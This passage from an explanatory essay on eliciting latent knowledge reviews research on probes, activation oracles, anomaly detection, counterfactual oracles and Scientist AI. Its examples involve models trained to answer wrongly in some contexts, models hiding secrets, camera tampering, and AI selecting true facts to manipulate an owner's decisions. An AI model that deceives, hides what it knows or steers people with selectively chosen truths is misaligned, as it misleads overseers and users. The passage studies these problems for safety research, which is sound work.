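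Another approach is to train the probe on correct labels for easy questions and check whether it still identifies correct answers to hard ones. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, finetuned eight base models separately on each of 12 datasets. The resulting 96 models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and made systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for instance, a model prompted with Bob's name accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

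These models resemble the situation ELK describes, because each has learned the right answers but also to give wrong ones in some contexts. Mallen and his co-authors trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter in Bob's contexts, where the model's answers were unreliable.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. For each probe, they calculated how much of the difference between an untruthful and a truthful probe it recovered:

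share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts set the floor, with an average of 0.53, and a probe trained on true labels in Alice's contexts set the ceiling, with an average of 0.87. The best method, a labelled probe that read the activations for both possible answers, scored 0.79 and recovered 75% of the difference. When the questions were no harder than those in training, the best method recovered 89%.

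The training data for these probes was ambiguous in the same way as the data for ARC's reporter. In Alice's contexts, the truth and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could have learned to track either. Most probes in the middle layers still tracked the truth when Bob's name made the model answer wrongly. Some probes in later layers followed the model's answer instead, so the choice of layer mattered. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose probe did almost as well as the best layer's probe on questions like those in training.

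This is some of the best evidence against the idea that when two readers fit the training data equally well, training will usually produce the wrong one. But the experiment could not distinguish a probe that had learned the correct answer from one that had learned "what Alice would say", because Alice was right about every question. Probes trained on Bob's wrong labels also retained some of what they had learned when applied to Alice's contexts, where they did not track the model's answers. This suggests that a probe can learn a labeller's mistakes as a stable feature.

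The comparison with CCS was discouraging for label-free methods. Trained on Alice's easy questions, CCS recovered 54% of the difference. When it also trained on questions too hard to label, which was supposed to be its advantage, it recovered only 15%. It was also sensitive to wording: on Mistral 7B, varying the phrasing of the prompts cut its recovery from 67% to about zero, while the best labelled method fell only from 87% to 83%. However, CCS rarely learned to follow the model's output, and Mallen and his co-authors suggest trying to build that property into a labelled method.

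A benchmark by Fabien Roger and colleagues, also from 2023, tests methods for detecting measurement tampering, such as interference with the vault's camera. According to Mallen and colleagues, Roger's team trained models on proxies for an outcome, much as camera footage is a proxy for the diamond's safety. The team then trained probes and finetuned models only on cases where the proxies were accurate, and measured how reliably these probes and models predicted the real outcome. Mallen and colleagues consider their own test closer to supervising a capable AI, because Roger's team had not trained knowledge of the real outcome into its models. A detector could therefore fail because the model had never learned whether tampering took place.

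### Activation oracles

A probe gives a score for one kind of question. To answer other questions, developers would have to train more probes or use a reader that understands language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) studies such a reader. An activation oracle is a language model finetuned to take a target model's activations and a question in ordinary language, and to reply in words. It is close to what ARC meant by a reporter, although it is a separate copy of the model and not a second head on the same network.

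Karvonen and his co-authors trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about the hidden instructions in synthetic conversations, such as what tone the assistant had orders to use.
- Yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets, including "Is this statement true?"
- Passages of text from which the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) before or after the activations it received.

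The third task needs no labels, because the text supplies the answers. The second uses labels, including labels of truth, so labellers' mistakes could enter the training there. People did not rate how convincing the oracle's explanations were, so the training had no direct reward for persuasion. Karvonen and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as a possible future improvement. If the reward depended on people's opinions of the answers, that training would turn the oracle into an approval-trained reporter.

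The researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. Another model followed hidden instructions written in code, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracles had never trained on activations from these models. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracles also did at least as well as the best method that used only the model's outputs.

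These results show that reading a model's activations can sometimes reveal what it has learned not to say. But the secret-keeping models had learned to hide the word only from people reading their text, so the experiments test only the case where nothing has selected for activations that mislead an activation oracle. The oracle also often guessed wrong. Its training did not teach it to express uncertainty, so it would usually answer even when its confidence was low, and a vault owner would have trouble telling which answers were guesses.

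*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a further difficulty called text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the text that the target model was reading and answer from that text alone. The human simulator takes a similar shortcut when it answers from the predicted video.

Karvonen and his co-authors checked for this by finetuning models on invented biographies and then giving the models only a person's name. The oracle had to report facts it could not recover from the prompt, such as the person's favourite food. Accuracy was about 5% for an untrained reader, 14% for oracles built on open models, and 35% for one built on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles therefore extract some knowledge that is not in the text, but they miss most of it. Part of the shortfall may come from the target models, which answered open questions about the biographies well but did little better than chance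 on yes-or-no versions.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes improving the oracles with better conversational data, text that the target model has written, and activations from several layers and positions at once. It also proposes making the activations influence the oracle more strongly. It predicts that the largest gains will come from better training tasks that need no labels. Such tasks would reduce the oracle's dependence on human judgement, but an oracle could do better on them by learning to reconstruct text well, without becoming better at reporting what the target model knows.

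### Beliefs inferred from behaviour

All these methods assume that a model has something like a stable belief to find. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this assumption using only models' outputs. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three settings. The model had to decide whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher result.

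For every case, the model answered 16 prompts, including requests for a probability, bets at different odds, and decisions with different costs for each kind of mistake. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all the answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z)) and β is positive

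A positive β means the model becomes more likely to say yes as its belief gets stronger. If the model has a coherent belief, an observer should be able to estimate z from some of its answers and predict the rest.

This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, and a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined. Weaker models were much less consistent. They often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the same decision was framed as a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest models.

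Smolin and Wilder estimated z from the model's own responses, so they did not need labels for the truth. A human simulator would also look coherent by this measure. Shown the robber's screen, it could give a 99.995% probability that the diamond was safe, accept bets at long odds and decline to send a guard. All of its answers would fit one value of z, the viewer's belief. The method can show that a model acts as though it believes something, but not that its internal computation supports that belief.

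Behavioural evidence may help developers interpret a probe. If a model's behaviour suggested that the diamond was safe but its activations suggested that it was gone, developers would have reason to investigate. Smolin and Wilder similarly see their approach as a complement to methods that look inside models.

They also found that a model's belief can change as it reasons. With two of the models, they generated several lines of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model followed. A probe that reads the activations before the model reasons about a plan may therefore miss a conclusion the model reaches later.

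### ARC's turn to anomalies

ARC's researchers also moved away from training a reporter to answer questions. In November 2022, Christiano wrote about mechanistic anomaly detection, a method meant to detect when a model produces a familiar result for an unfamiliar reason. In the vault example, the predictor normally forecasts a video of a diamond because the diamond is there. If it forecasts the same video because a screen in front of the camera shows a diamond, its computation should differ from that in normal cases. Developers could then reject the plan without knowing what the difference meant.

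ARC has tried to define a "reason" through its work on heuristic explanations, which are arguments that account for a model's behaviour without proving that it must occur. ARC hopes to explain why the forecasts show a diamond in trusted cases and then check whether the same explanation covers a new one. This approach does not require translating the predictor's concepts into human ones, so ontology mismatch would matter less. It also does not produce answers that could persuade an evaluator.

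Mallen and colleagues tried a simple statistical version on their quirky models. They applied probes at every layer to Alice's easy questions, recorded the usual pattern of scores, and measured how far the scores on new questions departed from it. With the best probes, the detector gave a hard question from Bob a higher anomaly score than a hard question from Alice about 95% of the time, although it had seen no examples of Bob's behaviour. The detector did worst on datasets where the model had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests that it was detecting more than his name.

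Developers would also have to decide how unusual a plan must be before they reject it. Mallen and his co-authors warn that this may be difficult when the trusted cases are all easy, because an honest answer to a hard question can look unusual too. If the vault protected the diamond in a new way, the detector would flag that plan along with the thefts. A low threshold would reject many good plans, while a high one would make it easier for the planner to find a bad plan that looked normal.

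ARC's approach would need to explain how the model reaches its forecast in order to distinguish tampering from new but harmless reasons for that forecast. The statistical detector has no such explanation. Its success shows that untruthful behaviour can leave a recognisable trace in small models with simple, deliberately trained mistakes, but it is little evidence that researchers can explain the forecasts of a much larger network.

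## True answers chosen for their effect on the listener

If one of these remedies works, the vault's reporter becomes a direct translator, and every answer it gives matches what the predictor has computed. The owner can still form false beliefs, because something else may select which answers the owner sees.

Say the owner is deciding whether to keep the AI-run vault for another year. The predictor has worked out the results of ten independent checks, five favourable and five unfavourable. A check comes out favourable 60% of the time in a sound vault and 40% of the time in an unsound one. Each favourable result therefore multiplies the odds that the vault is sound by 1.5, and each unfavourable result divides them by 1.5. An owner who started at even odds and saw all ten would stay at 50%. But suppose that another program writes the owner's summary, and that its developers trained it to get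 renewals. It prints only the five favourable results:

1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, or a probability of about 88%

Every line of the summary is true, and the reporter would confirm each one. The reporter would also give the other five results correctly if the owner asked. An owner who knew that the program prints five favourable results whenever it has them would learn only that at least five of the ten were favourable, which supports about 69%. If the owner reads only the first half page, the program can achieve the same effect without omitting anything, by printing all ten results with the favourable ones at the top.

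### What narrow elicitation leaves out

Narrow elicitation, ARC's target, covers only questions that people can already understand, and Christiano and colleagues accept that it would generally miss subtle manipulation. A person might talk to someone who cleverly leads them to a position they would not really endorse, or catch a virus that gradually changes their values and has few other symptoms. A truthful reporter could confirm that this person is fed and unhurt. But it might attribute the change of mind to chance, because people have no concept for what caused it and can't distinguish a clever plan that works for reasons they don't understand from random noise.

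A more ambitious kind of ELK would reveal whether anything people would disapprove of had influenced a decision. Christiano and colleagues call this the most straightforward solution, but they think the methods in their report probably could not provide it.

This gap matters because ARC's plan depends on what people will later think. According to a reply in the online discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, ARC hopes to train AI on how much people like the actions it proposes, with ELK supplying the facts they need to judge them. The reply adds that this is no substitute for people deciding what they value. For questions too hard for anyone today, Christiano and colleagues sketch a chain of delegation. A person uses ELK to compare possible versions of themselves tomorrow and picks the one they would most trust, mainly on simple matters such as whether that version has missed a meal.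 Each chosen version picks a successor in the same way. The AI then acts on its prediction of what the last person in the chain would like. Someone who could change one person's mind along the way without being noticed might change the final verdict.

### The paperclip advertisement

In ARC's example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible picks a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. The advertisement need not contain any false statements. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and devotes their time to making them. Nothing in those five years looks wrong, so an AI that relied on the viewer's considered opinion would count this as a good outcome.

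Christiano and colleagues assume that this kind of manipulation is rare unless someone selects for it, and they do not try to find out how the advertisement works. The viewer could have seen many other advertisements and had no strong preference among them beforehand. In nearly all of those futures, the viewer would think badly of the paperclip outcome. They therefore propose that the AI go by the average opinion across futures that looked equally good in advance, and distrust a conclusion that appears in only one of them.

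Suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements. After 999 of them, the viewer would rate a future full of paperclips at 0 out of 100 and an ordinary future at 60. After the marketer's advertisement, the viewer would rate the paperclip future at 100 and the ordinary one at 20. The ratings average 0.1 for paperclips and 59.96 for the ordinary future, so the AI would not make paperclips.

The same comparison would expose the summary of the vault's checks. Of the 252 ways to choose five results out of ten, 200 would leave the owner's estimate at either 40% or 60%, and only one would bring it to 88%.

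To make such comparisons, the AI has to work out what people would have thought if events had gone differently. This is relatively easy when the alternatives are its own possible actions, since a planner considers those anyway, but much harder when they are advertisements that someone else might have chosen. Christiano and colleagues think the harder case could well remain an open problem after narrow ELK is solved. The AI may also be unable to follow the marketer's reasoning in detail. Christiano and colleagues hope that if it can foresee in general terms that an adversary will steer the viewer, similar reasoning will let it estimate what the viewer would otherwise have thought, but they are far from certain.

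The average can also be wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people think clearly only in air like today's and slowly go mad in any other mixture, without anyone noticing. Most of the atmospheres an AI could provide would then lead to mad opinions, so the average opinion would be mad too. They would therefore let the AI depart from the average when there is a good reason, such as one situation being closest to the conditions people are adapted to. They would not favour whatever happens by default, because the default may include the marketer.

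Discoveries raise a similar problem. If one book in a thousand contains a sound argument that the others lack, the readers it convinces are as unusual as the person who saw the advertisement. The comparison shows that their conclusion depended on an unlikely experience, but not whether that experience was manipulation or good evidence. It is therefore safer to investigate such a conclusion than to reject it. In the vault case, the owner can easily investigate by asking for the other five results.

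### Judges who live in a different future

If people reward an AI for pleasing their future selves, it may be easier for the AI to change them so that they are happy without money than to make money for them in a competitive economy. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose that people who don't live in a future should judge it.

In one possible future, for example, the AI lets thieves take the diamond and gradually persuades the owner that possessions are a burden, so the owner is delighted. But the owner in another possible future, whom the AI has not persuaded of this, judges that outcome after learning from the AI's predictions that the diamond is gone. The AI gains nothing by pleasing the robbed owner, because that owner's opinion does not count.

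Christiano and colleagues concede that the judge may want different things from anyone in the future being judged, and they mention other serious complications without working through them. The arrangement also creates an incentive to persuade the judge. The judge knows the other future only through predictions and answers, so a partial selection of true answers could mislead the judge as the summary misled the owner. Judges who choose their own questions are better protected than those who read a prepared report, but they still have to think of the right questions.

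### Rewards only for unread answers

The counterfactual oracle takes a more direct approach, since it can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke define that reward as

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity the question asks about, o is the oracle's answer, and S scores how close o is to F. I_E is 1 in an "erasure", a randomly chosen episode in which no one reads the answer, and 0 otherwise.

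The score has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the highest expected score by giving its true expectation of F. One such rule is S = −(F − o)². If erasures happen in 1% of episodes, an answer that is off by 3 lowers the oracle's average score by 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 compared with an exact answer. Making erasures rarer shrinks this penalty without changing which answer is best, but it slows learning, since the oracle learns only from episodes with erasures. At a 1% rate, getting 10,000 such episodes would take about a million questions.

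The best answer is the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. People often want this kind of prediction from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks hope the predictions will turn out false because someone acts on them. It proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so the developers do not have to discard real answers.

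Armstrong and O'Rourke add that if an erasure hides one oracle's answer, people must not ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict what will happen once people have read the second oracle's answer, which would bring back the influence that the erasure was meant to remove.

To ask whether a medical treatment works, Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, developers must actually test it whenever an erasure happens. In the vault they might have to fall back on a person's later verdict that the diamond is there (1) or gone (0), and the scoring rule shows how strongly this would reward the oracle for copying human mistakes. Suppose that the predictor gives a 2% chance that the diamond is there, but 97% of people who watched the video would say it is. The expected penalties are

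for answering 0.97: 0.97 × 0.03² + 0.03 × 0.97² ≈ 0.03

for answering 0.02: 0.97 × 0.98² + 0.03 × 0.02² ≈ 0.93

Waiting longer for the verdict would help only if someone eventually discovered the theft, for instance if a jeweller examined the stone and found that it was fake.

### Answers from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle is rewarded for answers that people read, and its safety comes from limits on what it can say. It chooses from a list of answers that its developers believe are harmless. A choice among 32 answers conveys at most five bits of information, which is too little for a persuasive speech.

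Two further conditions prevent an oracle from building up a dangerous message in pieces. Developers must reward each answer separately, so that the oracle gains nothing from a long-term plan, and they must finish scoring one answer before they ask for the next. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, developers split a question with 1,024 possible answers between two oracles, each of which gives five bits of the answer. If neither half can be scored without the other, the two oracles could produce a harmful answer together even though each half is harmless alone.

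These limits restrict how much the oracle can influence people, but not what it gains from doing so. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest using the oracle to pick a promising research project. Developers would fund its choice alongside a random project and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. In their proposal, this comparison can be entirely subjective, so the oracle would do best by choosing the project whose results most impress the judges, and those results may not be the soundest.

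A short list of possible answers can also contain several true ones, which lets the oracle choose among them. If the owner asks for one fact about the vault's condition, all ten check results are correct answers, and the oracle can name the one that earns it the most reward. A question with only one correct answer avoids this.

### Truth, belief and influence

These designs differ in whether the score compares an answer with the truth or with what someone believes, and in whether the answer can change its own score.

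| Score compares the answer with | Answer cannot affect its score | Answer can affect its score |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | Direct translator; counterfactual oracle with an automatic check | Low-bandwidth oracle that forecasts share prices |
| Someone's belief | Human simulator; counterfactual oracle with a human verdict | Persuasive oracle; low-bandwidth oracle with subjective judges |

The direct translator and the counterfactual oracle are in the same cell for different reasons. Developers can check the counterfactual oracle's answers against what happened. The direct translator is there because it behaves as developers want the reporter to behave, but they have no score that would guarantee this behavior. For facts that developers cannot observe, they can prevent the reporter from choosing answers for their effect on the listener and still end up with the human simulator.

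Neither property concerns which questions people ask or which answers reach them. Even if a direct translator gave all ten check results, those results could still produce the 88% summary.

### Whether Scientist AI reports truth or belief

The developers of Scientist AI want a system that reports what is true and has no incentive to influence its listeners. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, training assistants to please people makes them "care" about the consequences of their outputs, leading to problems such as sycophancy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system that generates explanations for its data and uses them to estimate the probability of any answer. Each question has a single correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect, though a real network would only approximate that probability.

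*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training data would separate facts from claims. If a guard writes in a log that the diamond is on its pedestal, the data would record that the guard wrote this, which is true even if the diamond is gone. Developers would reserve plain factual statements for measurements, completed computations, proofs and hypotheses. The system would have to consider "the diamond is on its pedestal" as one possible explanation of the guard's entry and give it a probability.

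Users could then ask about the guard or about the diamond. Suppose a fake is as likely as the real stone, and the guard would write the entry 99% of the time if the stone were real and 98% of the time if it were fake:

P(guard writes the entry) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 98.5%

P(diamond is there | guard wrote the entry) = 0.495 / 0.985 ≈ 50.3%

The separation works only if the system learns the intended meaning of factual statements. A careful person would also believe the measurements and proofs that developers mark as true, so the data would fit just as well if the factual form meant "what a careful person would conclude". Bengio and colleagues expect the system to learn the intended meaning because one fact can explain what many people say, but they call this an assumption that needs testing. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an audience member asked Bengio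 (2025) which part of the programme might prove hardest. He replied that the meanings of unobserved variables might drift. He has arguments that they should not, but cannot completely rule it out.

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also cover non-agentic systems like Scientist AI. Francis Rhys Ward co-authored both their paper and the 2026 paper on Scientist AI. If training favored neither of the two meanings, Theorem 5.2 implies that it could produce an evaluation simulator.

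A Bayesian system has a possible way out, because it need not choose one meaning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that it should average over every plausible interpretation and reject an action that is dangerous under some of them. In the robber's screen case, the diamond is there with a probability of 2% according to the predictor and about 99.995% according to a viewer. Even if the system gave 90% of its weight to the viewer's meaning, it would put the chance that the diamond has gone at

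0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.00005 ≈ 9.8%

A guardrail that rejected any plan with more than a 5% chance of theft would stop this one.

But each extra bit needed to describe an interpretation halves its prior weight. If the honest meaning took ten bits more than the viewer's, its weight would be about 0.1% and the guardrail would approve the theft. The estimate would stay above 5% only if the honest meaning were at most about four bits longer. ARC's argument that honest translation may be more complex therefore applies here too. Training could also fail to find the honest meaning, which would then get no weight.

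Bengio and colleagues accept that their design does not fully resolve ELK, since a network might hold beliefs that it cannot put into words. Bengio makes the narrower claim that, with enough data and computation, the system could be trusted when it is highly confident, though it might answer "unknown" about things it had worked out. He considers this sufficient for safety if people refuse any action that the system does not confidently rate as safe. This is less reassuring for someone who uses the answers to form an opinion. If the system happened to be confident about the five favourable checks and answered "unknown" about the rest, the owner would still reach 88%, even though nobody had selected the results.

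### Whether its answers can affect its training

Scientist AI does better on influence. Bengio and colleagues require "consequence-invariant" training, in which the score depends only on a fixed set of data and the system's prior assumptions. Developers must not reward a version of the system for the effects of its predictions, or choose between saved versions by their errors after release. Bengio would also rule out training that rewards the system for reducing the future errors it anticipates, because the system could reduce those errors by making people more predictable.

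This goes further than the counterfactual oracle, which still earns rewards from events after its answer. Some influence could still return between training runs, because Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add later events to the data for a new system, and those events may include the effects of the old system's predictions. The new system would still get no reward for persuading anyone. But if a company kept developing whichever system its customers found most agreeable, it would be selecting systems by customers' reactions, outside the formal training.

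Self-fulfilling predictions need separate treatment because more than one answer can be true. Suppose depositors would stay calm if the system announced a 5% chance of a bank failing, making 5% correct, but would panic if it announced 90%, making 90% correct. Most people would want it to announce 5%, but that still means choosing between two true answers by their effect on the listener. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the "scaffold", ordinary code around the predictor that follows explicit rules, so anyone who audits the code can see the rule behind the choice.

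### An honest predictor in a persuasive system

Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Their main result has the form

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training has favoured some over others. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many false predictions that fit together. Bengio compares this to winning at Go by luck. A player with a 1% chance of finding a good move on each of 100 turns has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of finding them all. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences. They do not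 measure either number for a real system.

The argument does not cover persuasion that uses only accurate predictions. A program could ask the predictor how likely the owner would be to renew after reading each of the 252 possible summaries, then print the one with the highest probability. The predictor's answers would all be honest, and the owner would read five true statements. Bengio and colleagues exclude from their guarantee both deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on the predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that people could use Scientist AI to develop persuasive narratives and tailored propaganda, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then doing it. An 80,000 Hours interview also describes deliberately building an agent on the predictor, with training meant to preserve its guarantees.

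The proposed defence is to use the predictor as a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. Suppose the harm is that the owner renews an unsound vault, and that releasing the selected summary raises its probability from 10% to 40%:

log(0.4 / 0.6) − log(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.79

A limit of 1 would block the summary only if the developers had thought to list this harm. A guardrail that checked only whether each statement was true would not block it. Developers could instead use ARC's comparison and have the predictor estimate what the owner would believe after reading each of the other 251 summaries.
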